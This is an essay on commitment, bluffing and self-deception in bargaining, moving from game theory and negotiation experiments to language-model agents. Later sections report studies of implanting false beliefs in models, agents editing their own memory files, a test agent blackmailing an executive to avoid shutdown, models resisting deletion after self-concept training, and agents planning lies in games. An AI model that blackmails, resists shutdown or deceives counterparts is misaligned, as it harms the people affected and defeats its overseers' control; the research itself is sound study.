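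A mimic who sincerely believes he would reject 1 unit, and then accepts it, gets the same 3 units as a mimic who is lying. If Trivers is right, the sincere mimic may also be harder to tell from a tough responder. In this game, a sincere belief that gives way when tested earns more than a genuine commitment, as long as few people hold such a belief.

Mimics do well only while proposers trust the signs of toughness. A proposer who offers 1 to everyone who looks tough keeps 9 with each mimic and gets nothing with responders who really are tough. This earns her more than offering 5 once mimics make up more than 5/9 of those who look tough. Mimics then get 1 unit and tough responders get nothing, so the tough responders, who gave the signs their meaning, disappear.

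Heller and Mohlin trace this objection to the economist Larry Samuelson, who raised it in 2001 against models that assume people can see one another's preferences. In response, Heller and Mohlin built a model in which the ability to deceive evolves alongside preferences. Each person has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. A more sophisticated person has some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated one. If she succeeds, she sees his preferences and can make him believe whatever she likes about what she will do. Otherwise, each sees the other's preferences.

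Suppose two people who cooperate get 5 units each, and someone who betrays a cooperator gets 7, so a successful deceiver in a population of cooperators gains 2 units. If the skill to deceive costs 1 unit and works with probability q, a deceiver's average net gain is 2q − 1, which is positive only if q is greater than 0.5. Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the lowest available ratio of the cost of sophistication to its chance of fooling the least sophisticated people. In this example, the ratio is 4 if q is 0.25 and 1.25 if q is 0.8.

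They proved that, under mild conditions, a population can stably cooperate if and only if the gain from betraying a cooperator is no larger than this ratio. In a population that does so, nobody develops the skill to deceive. They also proved that in most games only efficient outcomes, which give the players the largest possible total, can be stable. When deception takes too little effort for cooperation to last, the population therefore has no stable state.

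These theorems don't determine how people would divide ten units, since every accepted offer gives the two players the same total. The model also assumes that people see each other's preferences perfectly whenever nobody deceives them, and Heller and Mohlin stress how much their results depend on this assumption. In practice, a proposer may misread a tough responder who is hiding nothing.

The cost of deception still matters in the ten-unit game. If faking the signs costs a mimic c units, he averages 1 + 4p − c, and tough responders do at least as well as he does if c is at least 1 − p. Faking therefore has to cost at least half a unit when p is 0.5, but only a tenth of a unit when p is 0.9. The threshold falls as p rises because the mimic gains from his willingness to accept 1 only when the proposer fails to notice how tough he looks.

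## What it costs to believe one's own threat

A mimic who sincerely believes he would reject a bad offer, but then accepts it, loses nothing by believing it. A buyer whose belief really makes him walk away misses a good deal whenever the seller refuses his terms, while a bluffer could still pay the $18,000. If the seller is as firmly bound as he is, the buyer's conviction may also keep him from seeing that it is time to stop.

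### When the seller refuses

Suppose sellers give in to a bluffer with probability b and to a believer with probability t. Either buyer gains $4,000 when the seller gives in. When she insists on $18,000, the bluffer pays and gains $2,000, while the believer goes home with nothing. The bluffer therefore averages 4,000b + 2,000(1 − b) and the believer 4,000t, so believing pays only if

t > (1 + b)/2.

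If sellers give in to one bluffer in five, they must give in to more than three believers in five for believing the threat to work out better than bluffing. That is a difference of more than 40 percentage points, whereas self-deception in the Munich experiment would have raised the interviewers' estimates by about 2 points. Even if sellers never gave in to bluffers, they would have to give in to more than half of believers.

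Bluffing is risky too. Schelling pointed out that a concession may expose the bluffer's earlier commitment as a fraud and make the opponent sceptical of any new one. This matters to a union that bargains every spring, but hardly at all to someone buying one house.

The believer's losses also grow with the size of the threat. Schelling remarked that, as far as deterrence goes, no threat is too large, but threats sometimes fail. Suppose a union threatens a strike that would cost its members $10 million, to win them $1 million in wages. If the union would really strike, the threat loses money on average once management refuses more than one time in 11. If management refuses, officials who believe they have no choice will go ahead with a strike that bluffers could call off.

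### When both sides are bound

In Schelling's imaginary culture where "cross my heart" binds absolutely, whoever makes the first offer wins. He then supposed that the two sides bargain by post, and that an oath binds its writer on signing, before the other side can know of it. The buyer may swear to pay no more than $16,000 when the seller has already mailed an oath to take no less than $18,000. Both would gain from a sale, but their oaths rule it out.

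Let s be the chance that the seller has bound herself to $18,000, and suppose the two would also settle on that price if neither were bound. A buyer who stays flexible then gains $2,000 either way. If he binds himself to $16,000, he gains $4,000 when she is free to give in and nothing when she isn't, an average of $4,000(1 − s). Committing therefore gains him more on average only if s is below one half.

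| Chance that the seller is bound (s) | Average gain from committing | Compared with paying $18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $3,600 | +$1,600 |
| 0.3 | $2,800 | +$800 |
| 0.5 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 0.7 | $1,200 | −$800 |
| 0.9 | $400 | −$1,600 |

The threshold is lower if a failed sale costs the buyer more than the lost bargain. A buyer who would then have to spend $1,000 on temporary lodgings should commit only if s is below 0.4.

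A buyer who has convinced himself that sellers always give in will put s too low. If he thinks it is 0.3 and it is really 0.7, he expects to average $2,800 but averages $1,200. The error hurts him only when he puts s below one half and it is really above, so that he commits against sellers who are often as stubborn as he is. If he thinks s is 0.1 and it is really 0.4, he is too hopeful but still right to commit.

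According to Schelling, the fear that both sides will commit deters people from committing. It can deter a buyer who telephones his lawyer to place a bet, because the call gives him an occasion to ask himself whether the seller has done the same. A buyer who slowly talks himself into a conviction may never ask. The seller doesn't know when the buyer became convinced either, so the buyer's belief is like a commitment the seller hasn't yet heard about. Schelling thought genuine obstinacy or disbelief might be the best protection against threats, but he added that both sides lose if it fails to convince a threatener and he commits himself anyway.

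A buyer and seller stuck in this position may fail to undo their commitments, because one way out may favour the buyer and another the seller. Schelling advised helping an opponent who has decided to concede by showing that the concession fits his original position. The seller might say, for example, that $2,000 of the price is for the carpets and the stove. A buyer who was bluffing would be glad of the excuse, but one who still believes that he must not go above $16,000 may start arguing about what the stove is worth.

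### Two readings of the same lawsuit

Bargainers can also deadlock without making threats, because they expect different outcomes if they fail to agree. The best-known evidence comes from *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995). Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the study's design.

Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, a real judge's award of $30,560 applied, and each side's fees came to $25,000. The motorcyclist then kept $5,560 and the driver paid $55,560 in all, so any immediate settlement between those figures would have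 left both better off. Each $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money to the participants.

Before negotiating, participants guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and named a settlement that a neutral outsider would think fair. Some learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. Both groups negotiated with the same facts, roles and incentives, but those who had known their side while reading settled less often. Once the researchers allowed for differences in how participants saw the case, when they learned their side no longer seemed to matter.

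Earlier experiments had found that people with more biased views of a case were less likely to settle, but quarrelsome people might be both more biased and harder to settle with. Varying the order deals with this problem because quarrelsome people were no more likely to end up in one group than in the other.

Three of the same researchers later used the case to test a remedy. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked about half of 98 business students to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating. Of the 23 pairs who made lists, 1 failed to settle, compared with 9 of the 26 pairs who did not. Among pairs without lists, motorcyclists expected the judge to award $21,783 more than drivers expected, and legal fees averaged $27,308 per pair. Among pairs with lists, the gap was $4,676 and fees averaged $13,478.

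In another experiment, telling participants about the bias reduced neither the bias nor the number of failed negotiations. Participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. A buyer who has read Trivers may likewise spot self-deception in the seller but miss his own. In *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, Kohnz (2006) similarly concludes from theory that ultimatum bargaining breaks down when the proposer does not understand his own bias.

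The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their side first. But the difference was much smaller than in the original, and their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. They still count the replication as a success, partly because a biased weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the difference.

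Other experiments found similar results. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that the more biased two negotiators were about what was fair, the longer their costly simulated strikes lasted. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, changed people's confidence by giving them an easy or a hard task before they bargained over a sum that depended on their performance. Negotiations failed more than three times as often after the easy task.

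These participants were not carrying out threats. A motorcyclist who turns down $40,000 because she expects $60,000 from the judge thinks she will get more by refusing. The other side's refusal does not correct her belief, just as it does not correct the buyer who believes in a bet that does not exist, and by the time the judge rules it is too late to settle. The experiments are therefore better evidence about false beliefs of this kind than about a person's faith in his own resolve.

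A similar pattern appears in war, where the stakes are higher. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) open an article on confidence and aggression by quoting President George W. Bush's 2006 remark, "You can't fake it. You have to believe it." Also in 2006, Johnson and several of these colleagues reported that players in experimental wargames tended to overestimate how well they would do, and that the more players overestimated, the more likely they were to attack. The researchers measured the players' confidence but did not change it, so an appetite for fighting might explain both the confidence and the attacks.

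### When overconfidence pays anyway

Overconfidence can still be worth having, even if nobody else notices it. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two individuals who can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one wins the prize. Each claims the prize if she thinks she is stronger, but she misjudges her rival's strength by a fixed amount, as often too high as too low.

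Suppose that error is 10 points, and a woman is 5 points stronger than her rival. If she sees her own strength accurately, she will think him stronger half the time and leave him a prize she could have won. If she overrates herself by 10 points, she will never make this mistake, but she will sometimes challenge rivals who are 10 to 20 points stronger, whom she would otherwise always avoid.

Suppose her rivals see themselves accurately. A rival who is up to 10 points weaker contests her claim half the time, so each extra claim against him is worth r − c/2 on average. A rival who is 10 to 20 points stronger always fights, and she loses c. If she meets both kinds equally often, overconfidence benefits her when r − c/2 is greater than c, or when r is more than 1.5 times c. Johnson and Fowler find that above this threshold, the only stable population is an overconfident one. When they let errors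 vary continuously in size, the threshold falls to about 0.7 times c, so overconfidence can benefit her even if each side loses more by fighting than the prize is worth. When the loss from fighting is far greater than the prize, underconfidence does better.

Johnson and Fowler stress that nobody in the model can see anyone else's confidence, so none of the advantage of overconfidence comes from bluffing. Overconfident individuals gain by claiming prizes that stronger but cautious rivals leave alone, and by not avoiding fights they would win.

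The result does little to reassure the buyer, because a fight in the model always produces a winner, whereas a buyer and seller who both refuse to move get nothing. Individuals in the model who claim every prize, however strong they think the rival is, also do worse than moderately overconfident ones, who still back away from someone much stronger. A buyer who would hold out against any seller, whatever he learned about her, is more like the individuals who claim every prize.

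Johnson and Fowler also found that the best level of bias rises with uncertainty about rivals. They expect people to be most overconfident where they understand their opponents least, as in international relations, and warn that such situations may be the most dangerous.

### Racing to commit first

If both sides can bind themselves, each wants to do so first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this can push agents to commit too soon, sometimes with disastrous results, and that building AI systems that can modify themselves may set off such a race. The argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. As Kokotajlo defines them, these agents do not care whether someone behaved badly to create their present options. If the seller has already bound herself to $19,000, a buyer of this kind pays, because gaining $1,000 is better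 than gaining nothing.

He would therefore do better to bind himself before he finds out what she has done. Schelling noticed the same advantage in a bargainer who cannot receive messages, since no news of the other side's commitment can deter him. Self-deception serves a similar purpose if it stops the buyer from thinking about her position. But a buyer who commits without knowing the seller's position is also more likely to face a seller who has done the same.

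One reply to Kokotajlo is that the slower party need not give in. Suppose the seller thinks $18,000 is fair and accepts any committed demand for $16,000 slightly less than half the time. The buyer's average gain from making that demand is then slightly less than the $2,000 he would gain by offering $18,000. This policy deters a buyer who understands it, but not one who sincerely believes the seller will give in. Slightly more than half of the seller's negotiations with such a buyer would end without a sale.

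Agents could also plan for a clash when they make commitments. In its 2019 research agenda on conflict between AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation suggested that each side bind itself to carry out its threat only if the other refuses an agreed split.

To see why both might accept this, suppose the buyer can commit to $16,000 and the seller to $20,000. If neither commits, they settle at $18,000, and if both do, the clash costs each of them $1,000. In the equilibrium where both decide at random whether to commit, each does so two-thirds of the time and gains only about $667 on average. Any price from about $16,700 to $19,300 would be better for both. The foundation concedes that the scheme may fail if the two sides disagree about how to choose the split.

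A contract can include such an exception, but a man who has come to believe that he could never pay more than $16,000 has not made one. A proposed waiting period has the same problem. It would let agents see each other's commitments and withdraw their own before they became binding, but an agent that has made itself believe it is already bound would see nothing to withdraw, unless it had kept a copy of itself that could call off the threat.

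## How deeply a language model believes what is written into it

A person who wants to adopt a useful belief has to do so indirectly, by rehearsing it or avoiding evidence against it. In a software agent built on a language model, people can rewrite some parts directly, and the agent can rewrite some of those itself. The model may not believe what it then reads, and researchers have begun to measure whether it does.

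### What an agent can rewrite

A language model's output depends on its parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) and its prompt (the text it receives each time it runs). To turn a model into an agent, developers add a program that assembles the prompt and gives the model tools, such as a file editor. The parameters normally stay the same while the agent works, so the agent remembers earlier sessions only through what the program puts back into the prompt.

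Some of the prompt is fixed. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the program behind these open-source agents writes standard sections for every run, including ones on tools and safety. An agent can change some of its own settings, but the tool it uses blocks changes to those that govern approval and security when the agent runs commands.

The program then adds text files from the agent's workspace, including one describing its identity and one holding its long-term memories. In the template for the identity file, OpenClaw's developers tell the agent that it wakes up fresh each session and that these files are its memory. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by a Northeastern University group that runs several such agents, confirms that the agents can read, edit and extend all these files. The lab's agents also keep hard rules in writing, because an agent may understand a principle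 and still not follow it.

Other agents have similar abilities. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, distinguishes instruction files, which the user writes and Claude edits on request, from memory files, which Claude writes on its own initiative. Hermes Agent also saves memories itself, but Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that a saved memory enters the system prompt only from the next session. If such an agent saves a memory halfway through a negotiation saying that it has placed a bet, it can still see that statement in the conversation, but its system prompt stays the same for the rest of the session.

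| Part | Who can rewrite it | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | The developer or operator | When the program next builds the prompt |
| Identity and instruction files | The user and the agent, though Claude Code's agent does so on request | The next turn in OpenClaw, the next session in Hermes Agent |
| Memory files | The agent and the user | The next turn in OpenClaw, the next session in Hermes Agent |
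| Parameters | Anyone able to train the model | After a training run |

These products let an agent modify itself by editing text, and none of these documents describes a way for it to retrain the model it runs on. An agent with money, computers and a model whose parameters are public could presumably start a training run, as researchers do.

Text restrains an agent only if the model acts on it. Anthropic describes both kinds of file as "context, not enforced configuration." It advises users who want to block an action regardless of what Claude decides to set up a hook, which is a command that the program runs at a fixed point. OpenClaw likewise describes the safety rules in its prompt as advisory and relies on tool restrictions for enforcement. So an agent that writes "never pay more than $16,000" in its identity file has only advised itself. If its owner sets the program to reject larger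 payments, the agent cannot make them while that setting remains, whatever it believes.

The file may not even reach an agent's sub-agents. When an OpenClaw agent starts a sub-agent, the program leaves out the identity and memory files. A sub-agent sent to bargain for the house would not receive a limit written there unless the main agent passed it on.

### Measuring belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, define belief depth as how closely a statement implanted in a model behaves like knowledge the model gained in ordinary training. They ask whether the model uses the statement in tasks only indirectly related to it, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as its prior knowledge.

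Suppose an agent's files contain the false statement that it has staked $5,000 on not paying more than $16,000 for a house. If the agent believes this deeply, it will budget for the possible loss even when no one mentions the bet. It will also keep maintaining that the bet exists when the seller argues otherwise. An agent that only repeats the statement when asked might do neither. The definition leaves open whether a language model believes things as a person does, but it covers what a seller would want to know.

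Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. They tried three methods:

- For prompting, they had another model write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best.
- For mechanistic editing, they altered the parameters that link a subject to a particular fact, for example changing the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.
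- For synthetic document fine-tuning, they generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the false fact as true, and trained the model further on 40,000 of them. They mixed in as many ordinary web pages, partly to stop the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations.

The facts varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted minor news stories or contained subtle technical errors. The most blatant contradicted basic knowledge, for example by stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

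To see whether the model used the claims about cakes it had been given, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. Prompting and document training both led the model to act on the less blatant falsehoods in tasks like these, while mechanistic editing mostly failed to do so.

Prompting and document training produced different results when the researchers challenged the false fact. They told the model that somebody had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it, and some of these tried to persuade their opponent by citing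 details from the documents.

Giving the trained models more time to reason did not help them recognize the falsehood. The researchers repeated the document training with Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-32B and had it reason for increasingly long periods before answering. In one answer, it mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

Document training worked less well for blatant falsehoods. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A bargaining agent with such an inconsistent belief might refuse $18,000 when the seller asked for a decision, but accept it when she asked the agent to check its reasoning.

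The evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Ordinary probes classed most of the falsehoods as true, whether the researchers had implanted them by prompting or by document training. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, classed most of them as false and missed only the most plausible ones from document training. Slocum and colleagues add that a model may represent a fact differently without disbelieving it. For instance, the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected that difference. The main evidence against prompting is therefore how the models responded to challenge.

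An agent that has only read about the bet in its files may still walk away when a seller refuses, because the refusal does not in itself challenge the agent's belief in the bet. But a belief that lasts only until someone questions it will not help the agent much against an experienced seller.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

Going by the results so far, most agents cannot give themselves deep beliefs, since an agent can edit its files but does not usually train its own model. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a prompt edit produce belief as deep as training does. They wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed inside a particular tag.

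They built a set of about 10,000 false facts in 31 subjects, from astronomy to video games, and generated documents that presented each fact as true. During training, each document followed a prompt that had the document's fact in the tag. They then put new facts in the tag and tested whether the model acted on them. An answer counted as belief only if the model never named the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning.

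On simple questions, Qwen3-8B, a small model, showed belief in new facts at a rate of 0.09 before this training. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The size of this rise calls for cautious interpretation, because the original model also went along with some of the tagged facts. It scored close to zero in the main tests because it almost always said where the facts came from. So the training changed both how the model spoke about its sources and how often it acted on what it read.

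Sutradhar and Roger therefore examined the model's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which translates that activity into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" were among the ten strongest. Just after the original model read a false fact in the tag, the average count was 0.534, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. In the trained model, the counts were 0.013 for a false fact and 0.010 for a true one. The trained model did not seem to be rejecting the facts internally, at least not in a way this list of words would detect.

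The model still gave up its belief more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about one particular fact did. In one version of this test, a user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the false fact. The original model still held the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model at the end of 47%. A further round of training, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, raised this to 55%. If an agent's belief in its bet were as robust as this, a seller could talk it out of the bet about half the time by contradicting it twice.

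Sutradhar and Roger warn that the extra training may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without deepening its belief. Results from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, are another reason for caution, because it was mostly following the tag. After training on 1,000 or more facts, it acted on about 90% of new ones, but at most 20% of the time without naming the source. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary document training worked better in larger models.

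The method is a research tool for testing how models behave under false beliefs, and Sutradhar and Roger do not recommend it for deployed models. But if a developer trained an agent this way and let it write in the tag, the agent's edits would have some of the effect on its beliefs that otherwise only training has. The agent could then implant a belief in itself within a second, though it would hold that belief less firmly than one it had learned from thousands of documents.

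### "I was bound yesterday"

Besides blatant falsehoods, the trained model had most trouble with events dated after its training data ended, even though nothing in that data contradicted them. Sutradhar and Roger explain that a model with no other knowledge of an event attributes it to the prompt. Slocum and colleagues found such facts among the easiest to implant by document training, and even their stricter probe could not distinguish them from genuine knowledge. Document training adds the event to the rest of what the model has learned, whereas an event that appears only in a prompt has an obvious source.

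Most claims to be bound are of this kind. "I placed the bet yesterday" and "my owner authorised only $16,000 this morning" describe events that happened after the model's training. Unless someone retrains the model, it can know about them only from its files or the conversation. The beliefs that would be most useful to a bargaining agent are therefore among those a prompt implants least well, even in a model trained to believe its prompt.

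This conclusion may be too strong for an everyday bet. Several of the study's invented events were spectacular, such as the disappearance of Jupiter's Great Red Spot or the discovery of a new fundamental force. A model might well attribute such news to its prompt but still accept a note saying that it had placed a bet.

Naming a source also doesn't imply doubting it. A man who says "according to the contract in my drawer, I lose $5,000 if I pay more" may be entirely convinced. Sutradhar and Roger count answers that name a source this way as failures because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge, whereas a seller cares only whether the agent would walk away. But claims about events after the cutoff also held up poorly when the model had to defend them against push-back. And if an agent names its memory file, the seller can challenge it by asking who wrote the file. An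 agent that can write its own memories has some reason to doubt them.

An agent that really placed a bet yesterday also knows about it only from a note, so a seller may talk it into breaking a real commitment.

### Gemini and the Qwen prompt

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that prompts may sometimes change a model's beliefs more thoroughly than these experiments suggest. This affects how researchers test for lying, because if a prompt has changed what a model believes, the model is not lying when it contradicts what it said without the prompt.

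Researchers gave Google's model Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, in ordinary wording such as that it was a helpful assistant trained by Qwen's developer. Gemini kept to this identity unless the researchers questioned it at length and presented convincing evidence, or used contrived prompts like those people use to bypass a model's safety training.

Less believable roles were easy to remove. In scenarios from MASK, a test of honesty in AI systems, the model might play a secret service agent guarding a facility underneath the White House. When the researchers told it that it could stop roleplaying and asked it about itself, it almost always said it was Gemini. It also dropped the Qwen identity if the prompt had told it to "pretend" to be Qwen.

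Smith and colleagues suggest that plausibility may explain the difference. They asked several Google models whether each prompt was likely to come up in real use. The newer and larger models rated most of the MASK scenarios as implausible, and all the models rated the Qwen prompts as much more plausible. When Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed who had written the MASK prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

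Obedience could also explain the result. Gemini is trained to follow its system prompt, so it may say it is Qwen because it was instructed to. Smith and colleagues doubt this because the instruction to pretend did not have the same effect. But permission to stop roleplaying cancels an instruction to pretend, while a model told that it is Qwen has no role to stop playing. An obedient model would therefore still say it is Qwen after receiving that permission, even if it did not believe it.

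Plausibility would partly reconcile these results with those of Slocum and colleagues, who also found blatant falsehoods the hardest to implant, but the strength of the challenge may explain more. In the Llama experiments, an opponent argued against the false fact, whereas Gemini was at first told only that it could drop a role. When Gemini was shown convincing evidence, it stopped claiming to be Qwen, so its belief may have been no deeper than Llama's. Sutradhar and Roger's test was also stricter, because it would have failed a model for saying "my instructions say I am Qwen", an answer the Gemini test accepted.

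To separate these explanations, researchers could prompt one model with statements ranging from ordinary to absurd, then tell it that it may drop each statement, and finally show it evidence against each one. If plausibility matters, the model should keep the ordinary statements more often than the absurd ones after seeing the evidence. If it keeps the ordinary statements when allowed to drop them but abandons them when shown evidence, it was probably following instructions.

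In either case, a modest claim would serve a bargaining agent better than a dramatic one. "My owner's limit is $16,000" might appear in a real system prompt, while "I will destroy myself if I pay more" looks like something a safety researcher would write.

### Beliefs about oneself

Most of these experiments implant beliefs about the outside world, and in all of them researchers, not agents, choose what to implant. Slocum and colleagues say their results cover isolated factual beliefs and may not extend to beliefs about what one should do. Gemini's belief about its name is closer to a belief about commitment, but it is not a belief about what Gemini would do if a seller refused its offer.

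Sutradhar and Roger also tested some statements about an agent's own situation. Their trained version of Qwen3.6-27B played an email assistant that had discovered the affair of an executive who was about to shut it down, and they counted how often it resorted to blackmail. Stating in the tag that the situation was real made no clear difference. They claim nothing about belief here, because an agent might act on such a statement without believing it.

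How the agent's goal was worded may have mattered. The agent blackmailed the executive in 11 of 60 runs with no stated goal, and in 23 of 60 when instructed that its primary goal was to achieve results, putting what works ahead of ethical concerns. When the tag presented the same goal as a fact about the agent, it did so in 14 of 60. The sample is small, but an agent may bind itself more by writing "refuse any price above $16,000" than by writing "I am an agent that refuses any price above $16,000."

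Training a language model on statements about itself can have a large effect on its behaviour. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Each version of a model learned a different answer: its parameters, the process now running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The researchers removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a wish, intention or value.

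They then asked each version to approve or reject a proposal to end one of these things. Models that identified with their parameters became 45 percentage points more likely to reject deleting every copy of them, and those that identified with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject terminating it. Models that identified with their goal became only 8 points more likely to reject replacing it. On matters outside the models' trained identity, 14 of the 20 average changes were towards approval, so most versions did not become more resistant in general.

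The models also seem to have worked out what their new belief implied. Those that identified with their parameters approved 74% of proposals to shut them down and hand their work to an identical copy, but only 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model, though nobody had trained them to resist anything. But they were choosing between options in a described scenario, where they lost nothing by resisting, whereas a buyer who walks away from the house gives up $2,000.

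A false belief about oneself can also help make itself true. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who believed they were incapable. On questions they had answered correctly, these models said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. They knew the answers as well as before, but they had become less capable for anyone relying on them.

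A model trained on the reactions of a stubborn bargainer might become more stubborn itself, even in disputes that its training never mentioned. In three of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, the belief took hold more strongly when the reactions appeared as the model's own replies than as the thoughts of someone called Sam. But the models' judgements of other people also shifted, including their judgements of a person who never appeared in the training. A model trained to think of itself as an immovable buyer might therefore come to think sellers are immovable too, and expect its threats to fail.

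*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes a related effect in four models trained on records of their own measured behaviour so that they could predict it better. The training also changed the behaviour, so the models were left with a description of how they used to act. An agent that trained itself on the record of its past firmness might end up more or less firm than the record shows.

None of these studies implants the belief that matters most to a bargainer, that it has already bound itself, and then lets a counterpart refuse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) offers a useful design for such a test. To find out whether models change their behaviour to earn rewards, the researchers trained models on about 4,600 documents for each of two opposing accounts of what was rewarded. The documents did not describe how AI models behaved, because a model that had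 read about other models changing their behaviour might simply have copied them.

A test of commitment could work the same way. One set of documents would describe the $5,000 bet as in force, and the other would say that the lawyer never placed it. Neither would show an agent walking away from a sale. The trained agents would then meet a seller who insisted on $18,000, first without comment and then with arguments that the bet did not exist. If only the agents whose documents described the bet as in force walked away, their belief in it would have changed what they did. Agents trained on stories of buyers walking out might also refuse $18,000, and the seller would lose the sale either way, but those agents might be copying the stories without believing in any bet.

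## Whether language-model agents know when their own claims are false

In the experiments on belief depth, researchers chose a falsehood and tried to make a model believe it, but agents also make false claims that nobody implanted. Suppose a bargaining agent tells a seller that it cannot pay more than $16,000. If it has just read in its instructions that it may spend $20,000, it is bluffing. If nothing in its instructions or tools sets a limit, and it never checked, its claim is unfounded. If it read the real limit but has since come to believe its own claim, it is doing something like deceiving itself. The seller reads the same sentence in all three cases. Recent studies give good evidence that agents bluff and make unfounded claims, but much weaker evidence that they deceive themselves.

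### What counts as knowing

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model making it believes to be false, even if it is true. For example, an agent that wrongly believes its owner has raised the limit to $20,000 tells a knowing falsehood when it gives the seller the correct figure of $16,000.

They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a claim. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the claim, such as the output of a tool. The model may deny the claim under some pressure or incentive but affirm it when researchers remove only that pressure or incentive. Or the model may have predicted certain training documents well, which it could not have done without taking the claim to be true.

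Evidence from the conversation is the easiest to collect, but it cannot reveal self-deception. Researchers who rely on it must assume that a model believes what its context plainly shows. A self-deceiver believes something else despite the evidence, so these researchers would count every self-deceiver as a liar.

### Planning one thing and announcing another

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues looked for bluffs by having agents write down their intentions before they spoke. Each agent in a group of five first wrote a private plan for what it would do and what it would tell the others. The agents then made public announcements in turn, read all the announcements, and privately chose the actions that determined their payoffs. Some groups used only one of three models, and others mixed them. Each group played ten rounds of one of six games. The experiment produced about 126,000 records,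 each covering one agent in one round.

In one game, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. Whatever the others do, a diner gains $3.80 by switching to the expensive dish, so each would like the others to expect them to order the cheap one. In groups of only GPT-5.2 agents, the agents broke their announcements 96.7% of the time, and had nearly always planned to.

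Other games gave different results. In the bar game, an evening out is fun only if fewer than half the agents go. In the volunteer game, everyone loses heavily unless somebody gives up a small reward. In the effort game, everyone's reward depends on the least effort anyone makes, so an agent gains little by misleading the others.

| Model and game | Announcements broken | Share of breaks already in the private plan |
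|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick, bar | 98.6% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.2, diners | 96.7% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, volunteer | 61.9% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, bar | 49.3% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2, volunteer | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, effort | 0% | no breaks |

The highest and lowest rates belong to different models, but each model's rate also varied a great deal. GPT-5.2, for example, broke 15.3% of its announcements in the effort game. Across all single-model groups, agents had already planned about four in five of the breaks.

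An agent that plans to break its announcement clearly knows the announcement is false. The researchers showed each agent its own plan again when they asked for its announcement, so an agent that announced the cheap dish could read that it planned to order the expensive one. Unplanned breaks can follow sincere announcements. In the volunteer game, GPT-5.2 usually announced what it had planned, then changed course after reading the other announcements. Similarly, a buyer who says he will walk away can mean it and later change his mind.

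Breaking an announcement was not always selfish. Llama agents in the diners game usually announced the expensive dish, which was more like a threat than a promise, and then ordered the cheap one. They ended up with almost the full $3 each.

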